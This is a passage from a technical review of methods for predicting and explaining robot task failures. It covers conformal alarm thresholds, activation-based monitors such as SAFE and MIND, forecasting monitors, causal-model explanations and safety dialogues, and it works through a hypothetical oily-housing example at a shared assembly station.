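3. Take the 95th as the threshold, and raise the alarm in future runs when the score goes above it.

To see why this works, imagine adding one new successful run to the other 99. If it is the same kind of run, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It is above the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, and the chance of that is 5 in 100. In general, for n runs and a target rate α, the threshold is the value in position

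k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.95 = 95.

Using the highest score from each run matters because the monitor checks the score many times. If a successful run has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold at each check, 64% of successful runs would set off a false alarm over 20 independent checks. Real checks aren't independent, so the figure would be lower, but false alarms would still accumulate over the run. FIPER's simple time-varying threshold has this weakness, and the guarantee that Römer and colleagues prove doesn't cover it.

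The number of runs limits how low the target can be. With 99 runs, if α is below 1%, k is 100, and there is no 100th value to take. A target of one false alarm in 1,000 successful runs needs at least 999 recordings. Römer and colleagues had ten recordings for each of their two physical tasks, so they couldn't set a target below 9%. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have recorded. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between 2% and 10%.

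The guarantee covers only false alarms. It would hold even if the monitor's score were a random number, in which case the monitor would raise a false alarm in 5% of successful runs and catch only 5% of failures. Römer and colleagues note that a guarantee about catching failures would require examples of failures, which FIPER deliberately avoids using. The guarantee also does not mean that 95% of alarms are true, as the handover example showed, and it does not identify the cause of an alarm.

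The guarantee also applies only to runs like the recorded ones. A new supplier, different lighting or a new worker could change the scores, and the engineers would then have to record new runs. Römer and colleagues averaged FIPER's results over target false alarm rates from 1% to 10%, with a mean of 5.5%. Even with the two thresholds that the guarantee covers, the "both" rule raised false alarms in 13% and 16% of successful runs. The most likely explanation is that the test included successful runs under altered conditions, which the guarantee excludes. They also used the same runs to train the first score and to set the thresholds, although the guarantee strictly requires separate ones.

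### Monitors that read the policy's internal activations

A neural network calculates thousands of intermediate values, called activations, between its input and output. SAFE, a 2025 monitor for VLA policies, uses a small second network to turn the policy's activations into a failure score. Unlike FIPER, SAFE learns from failed runs as well as successful ones.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAFE's training data can label correct actions as failures. Engineers usually record only whether a run succeeded, and SAFE applies that label to every moment of the run. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, SAFE labels the grasp a failure too.

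Their successor, Hide-and-Seek, also learns from the outcome alone, but its training uses two different rules. The highest score in a failed run must be clearly above the highest score in a successful one. Within each failed run, the software finds the moment when the score jumps most sharply, and the average score after the jump must be clearly above the average before it. This lets the monitor identify roughly when the failure began without anyone labeling that moment.

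Park and colleagues report that Hide-and-Seek improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7% over the best earlier monitor of this type. It also beat a monitor based on a vision-language model by 13.1% in accuracy and ran more than 2,000 times faster. Its alarms come near the moment the failure begins, so it is often closer to detecting failures than predicting them.

The main advantage of reading activations is speed, because the policy has to calculate them anyway. In a timing test in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), a policy took 67 milliseconds to plan its next movements, and SAFE added no measurable delay. With FIPER, which has to generate many alternative plans, the total was 225 milliseconds.

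The activations may well contain useful information about why the policy is moving as it does. But the monitor reduces them to one number, and it has learned only which patterns come before failure. The most a worker could learn from it about the reason for a warning is that the current pattern resembles those before earlier failures.

### Forecasting what the next movement will do

A scene can look perfectly normal while the robot is about to do something wrong. ReAP, the monitor that Liu, Qing and colleagues built, tries to catch the mistake before the robot makes it. It has two parts:

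- **A detector** compresses the current camera images into a short list of numbers and turns that into a risk between 0 and 1. It learns from successful and failed runs. In training, the target risk for a failed run rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.
- **A predictor** takes the same list of numbers together with the movements the policy proposes. It forecasts what the list will be after those movements, ten control steps ahead for most policies, and the detector's last stage converts the forecast into a risk.

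ReAP raises an alarm if either risk is above its threshold. In four sets of simulated tests, its balanced accuracy averaged 80%. On a physical two-armed robot it was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, with 40 test runs per task. The alarms didn't stop the robot in these tests, so the results don't show how many failures an alarm would have prevented.

The predictor does use the proposed movements. When Liu and colleagues swapped them for movements from another run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. But looking ahead gave little extra warning. With a policy called OpenVLA, the predictor on its own raised its first alarm 41% of the way through a failed run on average, compared with 45% for the detector, which looks only at the present. With another policy, π0, the two raised their first alarms at nearly the same point on average.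 These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. Forecasting 20 or 30 steps ahead was no better than forecasting ten.

ReAP raises an alarm when either its detector or its predictor does, which leads to more false alarms, as in FIPER. In one test with OpenVLA, each part had a false-alarm target of 15%. The detector flagged 14 of 75 successful runs and the predictor flagged 13. Both flagged six of the same runs, so ReAP flagged 21 in total, or 28%. With π0, ReAP raised false alarms in only 3 of 90 successful runs.

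ReAP can give one kind of reason that FIPER and SAFE can't. Because it scores proposed movements, it could compare the planned movement with an alternative and report that the alternative is less risky, which is close to a contrastive explanation. The explanation still wouldn't mention the oil, because the forecast is a list of unlabeled numbers.

### Does the alarm come before the failure?

FIPER's published results give the time of the alarm but not the time at which the failure begins. An alarm 30% of the way through the maximum run length could therefore be early, or it could be useless because the robot has already dropped the part. Failed runs also tend to last longer, because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. Römer and colleagues found that monitors which add up their scores from the beginning of a run detect failures mainly by their extra length.

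Liu and colleagues used a vision-language model to estimate, from recordings of failed runs, when each failure began, then measured how long before or after that point each monitor raised its first alarm.

| Monitor | OpenVLA: failures caught, out of 75 | OpenVLA: average alarm | π0: failures caught, out of 60 | π0: average alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 51 | 49% of the run too late | 51 | 18% too late |
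| SAFE (simpler version) | 37 | 5% too late | 51 | 2% too late |
| ReAP | 61 | 8% early | 47 | 4.5% early |

With π0, all three had a balanced accuracy of about 87%, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference in timing. Only ReAP warned before the failure on average, but with π0 it missed more failures than the other two.

The team that built ReAP produced these figures, and the comparison wasn't entirely even. It retrained SAFE with the steadily rising risk targets that it uses for ReAP. With its original labels, SAFE was more accurate on OpenVLA (80% instead of 69%), but its alarms came much later. OpenVLA normally produces one definite movement at a time, so the team had to generate artificial alternatives for FIPER to measure. The 49% is therefore a poor measure of how FIPER performs with the policies it was designed for.

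Predicting a failure 8% early may not give a person enough time to react. In a 20-second run, 8% is 1.6 seconds, but the worker under the housing needs about 2.1 seconds to react to a familiar tone. The run would have to last at least 26 seconds to give that much warning. There may be extra time between the start of a failure and the moment it can hurt someone, as there is between the first creep and the drop, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure this.

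### A part that starts to slide

Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, built a monitor that looks for a specific precursor. Their robot arm moves a tray at full speed with a loose box on top, and the run fails if the box falls off. Two cameras film the tray from above and from the side. The software traces the outlines of the box and the tray, calculates how far each has moved and turned, and subtracts one from the other:

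sliding = movement of the box − movement of the tray

A neural network combines this with the images, the arm's position and speed, and its own recent risk estimates to produce a new estimate from 0 to 1.

Unlike the monitors above, PREFAIL has a risk scale with a physical meaning. A risk of 1 is the moment when the box falls, and 0.5 is the last moment when an emergency stop would still save it. To find that last moment, the researchers repeated each failed run and stopped the arm halfway to the fall. They then tried a later stop if the box stayed on, or an earlier one if it fell, and repeated this until they had narrowed down the time. A computer did this automatically in simulation, but people had to reset the box every time on the physical robot.

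In tests on 254 physical runs, PREFAIL was right 96% of the time, caught 98.5% of the failures, and was correct in about 94% of its alarms. Shangguan and colleagues counted an alarm as wrong if it came too late for a stop to help, which is a stricter and more useful standard than the one applied to the other monitors. An earlier method, which flags anything unlike past successes, flagged every run as a failure. But PREFAIL's results cover only one kind of failure with five types of box, so they can't be compared with FIPER's 78% on five quite different tasks.

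PREFAIL gives very little warning. On average, it raised the alarm when 93% of the time up to the last useful moment had passed. In one example the box fell after 0.86 seconds, and at that rate the alarm would leave less than 0.06 seconds to trigger the stop. Shangguan and colleagues treat a late alarm as an advantage, provided it is still in time, because the robot can work at full speed for longer, but a person beside the robot would want an earlier one.

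The monitor is best connected directly to the robot's controls. When the researchers let the arm slow down as the risk rose, it finished the example run safely in 1.3 seconds, compared with at least 1.8 seconds if it had moved slowly from the start.

PREFAIL is the closest to the monitor in the housing example, which also checks for creep. A worker can understand "The box is sliding on the tray" and, with more time, check it, but this reason doesn't specify whether the cause is oil, a worn surface or too much speed. Shangguan and colleagues used a learned model partly because they doubt that software can reliably identify friction and similar properties while the robot is moving. They also warn that the outlines become less reliable when something blocks the view, as a worker's arms around a housing would.

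### Failures that involve another person

FIPER, ReAP and PREFAIL were tested on robots working alone. LIBERO and VLABench, the two simulated benchmarks in the Hide-and-Seek study, also use robots working alone. Two collections of tasks from 2026 show what such tests leave out.

*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested three robot policies on 13 tasks with simulated people. The best success rate was 53% when the person gave instructions through gestures or demonstrations, 50% when the person and the robot had to coordinate, as in a handover, and 10% when the person interfered with the robot's work. Some robots started before the person finished signaling. Others moved too early or too late in a joint task, or kept to their original plan after the person got in the way.

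*HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents the second collection, 164 hours of demonstrations with a person at the same table as the robot. It compares policies trained on these with policies trained on demonstrations of the robot alone. When the robot and the person worked side by side, the typical failure was a collision. In joint tasks, the typical failure was that the robot started the next step before the person had finished theirs, for example dusting a shelf while the person was still lifting objects off it.

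Training with people present greatly reduced the collisions. The better of two policies drew back in all 92 cases where a person's arm entered its working area. The other yielded in 89% of such cases in one task and 95% in another. Song and colleagues had to teach the robot deliberately to draw back. In an early version, the people operating the robot merely paused it when someone reached in, and the policy that learned from them often hit the person.

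Both studies tested policies without a failure monitor. There is some work on monitors for shared tasks. Shangguan and colleagues, for example, cite a 2024 dataset for detecting failed handovers. But the published results described above for FIPER, ReAP and PREFAIL don't show whether those monitors would detect a robot that acts too soon or is about to hit a coworker.

FIPER and PREFAIL may be less reliable when a robot works with people. A robot that lets go of a part before the worker has hold of it may be making a familiar movement in a familiar scene, without hesitation, so both of FIPER's scores could stay low. If FIPER has learned only from runs without people, a worker's arm makes every scene unfamiliar. The first score would then be high in good and bad runs alike, and the "both" rule would depend entirely on the second. PREFAIL tracks the object and the tray but not the person.

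A robot that puts a can in the right bin but knocks the worker's hand on the way has succeeded by the usual standard. ReAP and Hide-and-Seek could in principle learn to recognise such runs as failures if somebody labelled them that way. The labels could follow the standard used by Song and colleagues, who count a run as successful only if the robot handles the objects correctly, follows the order of the steps and touches neither the person nor anything the person is holding.

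Automatic collision avoidance, such as the check by Thumm and colleagues, can prevent many of the collisions without a learned failure score, but it cannot prevent the early releases.

Setting thresholds for shared work will also take more recordings, because people vary. Average success for the better HABIT policy fell from 76% to 65% when the person wore clothing in a colour new to the robot, and to 64% with people of a different build. Some of the failed runs would have succeeded with the original person, so scores from one worker's runs may not be valid for another worker. The 99 recordings at the housing station should therefore include everyone who works there, in their usual clothes and gloves.

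## How can an explanation be computed from an explicit model of the task?

Engineers can give the robot a model with named variables, such as grip force, weight or distance to the nearest person, instead of just a failure score. The robot can then use the model to explain why it predicts a failure, and people can check the explanation against the model.

### Why did the cube fall off?

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, had robots explain why a cube fell when they tried to stack it on another. Both cubes were 5 centimetres wide. The method compares the failed attempt with the most similar attempt that would probably have worked. It needs a model of the task first:

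1. The researchers choose the variables. These are how far the upper cube is off-centre from left to right and from front to back, how high above the lower cube the gripper releases it, and the colour of each cube. The researchers also define success as the upper cube staying on top.
2. A computer simulates 20,000 drops with random values for these variables. Because the values are random, no hidden factor can influence both the drop height, say, and the outcome. If the two are linked, the height must be affecting the outcome.
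3. The software divides each offset into five intervals and the height into seven, with about the same number of drops in each interval.
4. Statistical tests determine which variables affect the outcome. The offsets and the height do, but the colours don't.
5. For each combination of intervals, the software calculates the share of drops in which the cube stayed on top.

The result is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of how likely each effect is for every combination of its direct causes. Leaving out irrelevant variables keeps the table small. The table here has 5 × 5 × 7 = 175 combinations, with about 114 simulated drops for each. Including the colour of each cube, with four possible colours, would raise this to 2,800 combinations with about seven drops each.

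In one example, the robot releases the cube 5 centimetres above the lower one and 1.5 centimetres too far to the right. In the table, this drop has a 58% chance of success, but the researchers require more than 80%. The software therefore uses breadth-first search to find a better combination. It tries each of the six ways of moving one variable to a neighbouring interval, then every way of making two such moves, and so on, until it finds a combination above 80%. Releasing the cube from between 3.2 and 4.5 centimetres would give a 91% chance, so the robot's explanation is "The upper cube was stacked too high." This is a contrastive explanation, in which the robot identifies what would have had to be different for the action to succeed.

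### The nearest success and the cause

Moving the cube towards the centre without changing its height would also have been enough. "Too far to the right" is therefore as good an explanation as "too high", and the robot gives whichever the search reaches first. The search also treats all moves as equally large, although an operator may find some changes much easier than others. Engineers could weight each change by its difficulty so that the search prefers those an operator can make.

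Neither explanation includes the reason the arm released the cube in the wrong place. In *Explainable and Interpretable Methods for Handling Robot Task Failures*, Diehl (2025) defends this omission, arguing that people without technical training can more easily follow a description of what they can observe, such as a misaligned plate, than one of sensor errors or faulty motion planning. That is reasonable for plates, but at the housing station, "the grip is too weak" could be correct and still leave out the faulty force sensor that causes the weak grip.

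The simulation also has to resemble the real task. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro compared its probabilities with the results of 180 drops by each of two robots, and the two sets matched by about 70%. The real cubes started to fall off at lower drop heights than the simulated ones, in some cases at about 2 or 3.5 centimetres. A robot that followed the advice in the example might therefore still release the cube from too high.

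### A tower that falls two cubes later

A mistake may do no visible harm until several actions later. In *A causal-based approach to explain, predict and prevent failures in robotic tasks*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2023) extended the method to towers of three cubes on a base and used it to predict failures as well as explain them. Before the robot acts, the software looks up the chance of success for the planned positions. If that chance is below 80%, it searches for the nearest combination that would work and moves the cubes to the middle of the new intervals.

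In one of their examples, the first cube is 2 centimetres to the right of the base, the second is 1 centimetre to the right of the first, and the third is directly above the second. By our own calculation, the tower falls late because the cubes tip over only once their combined centre of mass is beyond the edge of the base, 2.5 centimetres from its middle.

| After placing | Position of the new cube, to the right of the base | Combined centre of mass |
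|---|---|---|
| First cube | 2 cm | 2.0 cm |
| Second cube | 3 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Third cube | 3 cm | 2.7 cm |

The first cube stays up by itself, the second brings the tower to the tipping point, and the third topples it. When the researchers tried this three times with a real robot, the tower fell once after the second cube and twice after the third. Under the model, the whole plan had a 5% chance of success. Centring the first cube raised this to 96%, so the explanation was that the first cube was stacked too far to the right. The corrected tower stood in all three trials.

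In another example, each cube was 1 centimetre to the right of the one below and 1 centimetre behind it. A model of single cubes detected no problem with any of the three placements, but the model of the whole tower gave a 4% chance of success. The tower fell in all three real trials. The nearest solution, with an 82% chance, moved only the first and third cubes, and it worked all three times. The explanation therefore identified only the first and third cubes as causes, although the second was just as far off-centre. It described one repair that would be enough, but people could easily mistake it for a full list of what was wrong.

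### What the 95% measures

In 40,000 simulated towers, the corrections reduced the share that fell from 81% to 4.3%. The reported prevention rate of about 95% comes from these two figures:

1 − 4.3 / 81 = 0.947

Correcting each cube separately with the single-cube model prevented 78% of the failures, so it helped to consider the tower as a whole. (A preprint, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, gives about 75% for the whole-tower method, because 20% of the towers still fell with the version of the model used there.)

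Despite the 95%, the model barely distinguished the towers that would fall from those that would stand. Out of every 1,000 towers, 809 would have fallen without correction, and the model flagged all of them, but it also flagged 189 of the 191 that would have stood. Lowering the required chance of success to 60% hardly helped, since the model still flagged 99% of the towers and more of the corrected ones fell. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro suspect that the intervals were too coarse and that the training data contained too many failures.

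They argue that an unnecessary correction is better than a fallen tower. That is true of an automatic correction, such as moving the gripper by a centimetre, but not of an alarm that makes a worker pull both arms out. The same distinction applies to FIPER's "either" rule.

The simulations also did not include the robot. The software started each cube from the corrected position, but a real robot with an inaccurate camera may not detect that it is about to release a cube 2 centimetres off-centre. The evidence that the corrections for whole towers work on a real robot is the six successful trials.

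### Asking a robot why it stopped

Some robots already act on explicit rules, so explaining their actions doesn't require a separate model. *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes answering a worker's questions from the same rules that control the robot. At every moment, the safety software checks the positions of the person and the robot, and their surroundings, against fixed limits such as a minimum distance. If a rule is broken, the software overrides the planned action. It records the situation, the action it chose and the rules broken.

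The table shows how the software would answer three questions if the robot stops lifting because a worker is 1.2 metres away and the limit is 1.5 metres. The 1.2 metres is our figure.

| Question | What the software does | Content of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did you stop?" | Looks up the broken rule in the record | The worker is inside the 1.5-metre zone |
| "Why didn't you continue lifting?" | Checks the alternative action against the limits | Lifting would break the minimum distance |
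| "What if I step back?" | Changes the worker's position in a copy of the record and checks all the rules again | Lifting could resume, if no other rule is broken |

The third question is the most useful for someone who wants to get back to work, because the answer can reveal a second obstacle. If something is also blocking the robot's camera, the worker can learn that stepping back won't be enough before trying it. The limits stay the same throughout, so asking questions can't shorten the required distance. The answer can still go out of date within a second if somebody else walks into the zone.

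Xu and colleagues illustrate the system with a mobile robot that carries steel beams across a building site. When a forklift drives through the robot's field of view, the visibility score drops to 0.52, below the minimum of 0.6, so the robot slows down. In a similar exchange, the robot has paused, and the worker asks why and whether the forklift was the reason. The rule covers only the visibility score, which a dirty lens could also lower, so the robot can name the forklift as the cause only if its record of the surroundings includes one.

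The worker then offers to guide the robot past the obstruction. The robot agrees to follow if the worker stays within one metre, which is inside the 1.5-metre zone that Xu and colleagues use in their example of a stop. They mention an order of priority for conflicting rules but don't give it, so we can't tell whether the robot would follow the worker or stop again. The operators of a real site would have to settle this before anyone relied on the answers.

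The researchers wrote a small set of rules and worked through a simulated record, without a physical robot or any workers. This shows that the answers can come from the safety software's own record, but not that a worker would understand them or make safer decisions.

### Letting the person correct the robot

The person can also know something that the robot doesn't. For example, the user of Besch and colleagues' wheelchair-mounted arm could correct its record of a closed drawer. The arm uses an approach called model reconciliation, which looks for where the robot's beliefs and the user's differ and then tries to resolve the difference.

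When a user asks why the robot can't do something, the software searches the robot's records in a fixed order:

1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Is the action in fact available? If so, the robot replies that it can do it.
3. Has the robot located the object in the room?
4. Is a condition for the action unmet? To pour from a thermos, for example, the robot must already be holding it. If no condition is blocking the action, the robot replies that it hasn't been trained to do it.

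A language model matches the user's words to the names in the records and phrases the answer. If the user objects, the system can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view, or it can overwrite the record. These corrections work only for beliefs about the current scene. Teaching the robot a new kind of object or action usually takes an expert.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 prepared cases with a digital copy of the robot, running each case three times. It was right every time about whether an object was missing from the robot's records, but only 79% of the time about unmet conditions. Its suggestions for recovery were right 78% of the time. Many of the mistakes about conditions came from unusual names, which can lead the language model to give the user the wrong reason even when the robot's records contain the right one. The records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product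 name, "ikea_bagganas", which the model sometimes took for a bag.

Adding a dictionary of such names raised the accuracy for unmet conditions to 92%. There were only 11 cases of this type, so the gain was four or five answers out of 33. The language model that wrote the answers also gave half of the marks, although its marks agreed closely with one researcher's. The researchers played the user in the pilot test on the real robot, so we don't know how well the system works for people with severe motor impairments.

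Users can also be wrong. That hardly matters with a drawer, but suppose the robot has weighed the housing at 16 kilograms and the worker insists that it weighs 12. If the worker could overwrite the robot's record, the robot would no longer have a reason to stop, even though its arm was still carrying too much. A worker who could overwrite the record of where people are could get around Xu and colleagues' minimum distance without changing it. Where a mistake could injure someone, we would let an objection trigger a new measurement and keep the robot stopped until that measurement supports the worker.

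### If the model has no entry for oil

Suppose that the housing is oily and the robot grips it with 150 newtons per jaw. Engineers have simulated many 12 kg housings, 70% of them dry and 30% oily, with grip forces spread evenly between 125 and 225 newtons. With the coefficients of friction from before, 0.5 for dry housings and 0.3 for oily ones, the chances of holding on are:

| Grip force per jaw | Surface not in the model | Known to be dry | Known to be oily |
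|---|---|---|---|
| 125–175 N | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| 175–225 N | 87% | 100% | 58% |

If the surface is one of the model's variables and the robot can detect the oil, the predicted chance of holding on is 0%. A firmer grip raises it only to 58%, below the required 80%, but a dry surface raises it to 100%. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's search would therefore produce the explanation "The housing is oily."

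If the model leaves out the surface, the predicted chance of success is 70%. A firmer grip would raise it to 87%, so the explanation becomes "The grip is too weak." Gripping with 200 newtons would work, but nobody would learn that the housing and the pads need wiping. The robot would also give the same warning for every dry housing it gripped with 150 newtons.

The problem would be worse if the engineers had simulated only dry housings. The model would then predict success and give no warning. If someone asked for an explanation after the drop, the published search would still produce one, because it tests the neighbouring combinations but not the starting one. It would again give a weak grip as the cause, even though the model gives both grip forces a 100% chance of success.

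With the other two methods, the missing variable causes different problems:

| Method | Likely answer if the surface isn't in the model | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive search | The grip is too weak | Nobody wipes off the oil |
| Safety dialogue with a limit on creep | The part is moving faster than the limit allows | The worker has to guess the cause |
| Model reconciliation | All the conditions for holding the part are met | The worker believes the part is secure |

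The safety dialogue's answer is the least misleading because it reports only what the robot measured. But it couldn't answer "What if I wipe the housing?", because it would have to change an entry for the housing's surface, and its record has none. Model reconciliation has a similar problem. A worker who objects that the housing is oily has given the right explanation, but the robot's model has no entry to correct.

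### What it takes to add a cause

Like the assumption checkers in the screw experiment, these methods can identify only causes that somebody has included. To detect an added cause such as oil, the robot needs a sensor or a test. For a causal network, the simulated trials also have to vary the cause enough to show its effect. Drop height, for example, was a cause of failure in the single-cube model, but most of the simulated cubes for the towers fell from low heights, and the statistical tests found no effect. The tower model can therefore never give drop height as the cause of a failure, although the researchers included it as a variable.

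Each new variable also multiplies the number of combinations. By our count, the tower model has 5,625 combinations of offsets, which leaves about 142 of its 800,000 simulated towers for each. One more variable with five intervals would reduce that to about 28. Reusing what a robot learned on a related task can help. Diehl reports that a robot with no data on stacking two cubes failed half as often when it used probabilities transferred from stacking one.

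In return, people can inspect the reasons before the robot goes to work. An engineer can check all 175 combinations for the single cube, find those with misleading explanations, and write instructions for each of the remaining reasons, much as chemical plants do for their alarms. The explanation also gives the reason the system acted on, provided that the same model triggers the alarm or the correction. If a neural network raises the alarm and a causal model then explains it, the explanation comes from a separate assessment of the danger, which may differ from the network's.

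If the housing starts to creep although the causal model gave it a 98% chance of holding, either something unlikely has happened or the model is missing a cause. The robot should then fall back on the "cause unknown" message and call a technician instead of searching for the nearest success.

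## How can an explanation be drawn from a learned policy?

A vision-language-action policy consists of billions of unnamed numbers, so software can't search it for the nearest success as it could search a table of grip forces and drop heights. Engineers can look inside the policy for patterns that match things people have words for. They can also show the camera recording to a second neural network and ask it what went wrong. The second network's answers are easier to read, but they are based on the recording rather than the policy. So far, neither method reliably identifies the right cause, and most of the explanations come after the failure has begun.

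### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

An older technique, feature attribution, gives each input to a model a share of the credit for the model's output. In *Robot Failure Mode Prediction with Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), Alvanpour, Das and colleagues applied it to models that predict whether a robot's grasp will fail. They trained several models on records of past grasps. Some, such as decision trees, were simple enough for people to read directly, while others were more accurate but opaque. They explained the opaque ones with SHAP, a feature attribution method that uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players.

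Suppose that a model predicts whether the housing will drop from two inputs, the grip force and the speed of the creep. Without knowing either, it predicts a 10% chance, the average over past runs. The force alone raises this to 30%, the creep alone to 50%, and both together to 90%. The force therefore adds 20 points if the model learns it first and 40 points if it learns it second. SHAP takes the average, 30 points. By the same calculation, the creep gets 50. In general,

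prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + …

where each φ is the share of one input, averaged over every order in which the model could learn the inputs. Here, 90 = 10 + 30 + 50.

Alvanpour and colleagues concluded that engineers don't necessarily have to give up accuracy to get explanations. Their model also predicts a grasp failure before it happens, so the explanation can come in time to change the grasp.

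SHAP explains the model's output, though, not what physically causes a failure. If the force sensor drops out, SHAP may attribute much of the predicted failure to grip force even though the jaws are pressing as hard as ever. People also need to understand the inputs. A worker can understand "grip force", but a policy that works from camera images has hundreds of thousands of pixels as inputs, and the worker would learn very little from seeing a share for each one.

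### Finding patterns inside the policy that deserve a name

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, a system that works with the policy's activations instead of its inputs. SAFE and similar monitors reduce the activations to a single score, whereas MIND first splits them into parts and names some of the parts.

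A single activation rarely means anything by itself. The policy has to represent more things than it has activations, so each activation mixes several of them. To separate them, Ahmed and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of patterns:

activations ≈ constant + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

Each u is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and α is how strongly that feature is on. The autoencoder learns the patterns by minimising

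reconstruction error + λ × (α₁ + α₂ + …)

The first term keeps the sum close to the original activations. The second pushes most of the α values to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features on. For OpenVLA, the autoencoder has 16,384 features for 4,096 activations, and in one set of tasks about 50 were on at a time. The autoencoder learns these features without labels, so they have no names at first.

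The researchers drew up a list of possible names before they looked at any feature. Some of these names, which they call concepts, describe a state, such as "bowl grasped". Others describe a decision, such as "gripper closing next". In simulation, the simulator records when each concept is true. A feature gets its name as follows:

1. For each concept, the software calculates the feature's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's firings during which the concept is true. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences during which the feature fires.
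2. It keeps the concepts with a precision of at least 90% and a recall of at least 5%, provided that the feature has fired at least 50 times.
3. It picks the one with the highest recall.
4. It tests the name on runs that played no part in choosing it. The name has to pass the same limits there, with firings spread over at least five runs.

Suppose a feature named "gripper closes next" fires in 200 frames, and the gripper does close next in 190 of them. Its precision is 95%. If the gripper closes next in 1,000 frames altogether, the feature's recall is 19%. The feature passes even though it is off in the other 810 frames. When it is on, its concept is very probably true, but we can conclude much less when it is off. Several features can share a name, so others may fire in some of the frames this one misses.

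In OpenVLA, MIND found features whose names stayed accurate from new starting positions and on an unseen task. The same rule produced no such names for single neurons or random patterns. The researchers also forced some features on to test whether they affect a policy's actions, and the results were mixed across policies.

### A gripper that closes too early

In the paper's main example, a robot has to put a black bowl on a plate, but the gripper closes short of the bowl. Somebody watching can't tell whether the policy's estimate of the bowl's position was wrong, or whether the estimate was right and the policy closed the gripper too soon. The repair depends on which error occurred. A wrong estimate might come from a knocked camera, while closing too soon probably calls for more training.

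During a run, MIND keeps five numbers for each named feature: whether it is on now, how often it was on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off over the last 16. The alarm multiplies each number by a weight learned from successful and failed runs, and adds up the results. It goes off when this score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. Because the score is a weighted sum, it divides exactly:

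s − s̄ = w₁(z₁ − z̄₁) + w₂(z₂ − z̄₂) + …

Here s is the current score, each z is one of the recorded numbers and w is its weight. The bars mark averages over the frames of successful runs. MIND then adds up the terms that belong to the same concept. With invented figures, and only one number per concept, the failed grasp could look like this:

| Concept | Weight | Value now | Usual value | Contribution |
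|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl grasped | −3 | 0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Gripper closing next | 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | +1.2 |
| Gripper near the bowl | −1 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Arm moving down next | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| **Total** | | | | **+3.0** |

The two largest contributions give the explanation. The policy decided to close the gripper while the feature for being near the bowl was still off, and it never represented the bowl as grasped. MIND reports this as an early closure decision. (SHAP would divide a weighted sum in the same way if it treated the numbers as independent.)

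A language model turns the result into a short note, and its instructions allow it to use only concepts from the record. If a feature never activated, the note must say that the policy didn't represent something, rather than state a fact about the bowl. This rule is sensible because the bowl may be safely in the gripper even when the policy doesn't represent it as grasped. But a worker in a hurry could easily read "the policy did not represent the bowl as grasped" as "the robot isn't holding the bowl".

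The contributions add up exactly to the alarm's score, but they don't prove that the early closure caused the failure. If two concepts usually occur together, such as "grasped" and "lifted", training could put the weight on either one and produce almost the same score. Ahmed and colleagues tested for this by refitting the alarm 20 times on resampled data. The concept that contributed most to an alarm stayed among the top three in a median of 90 to 95% of the refits, so the explanations are fairly stable. We are less sure about conclusions that depend on a feature being off, such as the diagnosis of early closure, which relies on "gripper near the bowl" being off. A feature can be given that name even if it misses most of the frames in which the gripper is near the bowl.

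Real alarms are also less clear than the example. In one failed run of the bowl task, the decision to close the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence and a forward movement 13%. The largest part, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but had become inactive, which shows only that something about the policy was abnormal.

### MIND detects failures better than it names them

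The researchers compared MIND with a monitor that used the same labels and thresholds but read all the activations without naming anything. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The share of successful runs that triggered a false alarm is in brackets.

| Policy and tasks | Unnamed activations | MIND |
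|---|---|---|
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, simulated, Spatial tasks | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, simulated, Object tasks | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, simulated, Goal tasks | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, physical robot, pot and lid on a stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
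| π0.5, physical robot, stacking cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

The names therefore reduce accuracy little, if at all, which is the most encouraging result in the paper. MIND's advantage on the first row is small, at about three false alarms instead of five in 88 successful runs.

On the physical robot, neither monitor was clearly better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to an operator stopping each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so that only 9 to 14% of the frames in those runs showed the failure, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA. The best of several variants they had fixed in advance scored 0.84 on the stove, though picking the best of several inflates the score. It caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in eight successful runs, and its alarm typically came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. If that held up in a larger test,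 it would help someone supervising several robots.

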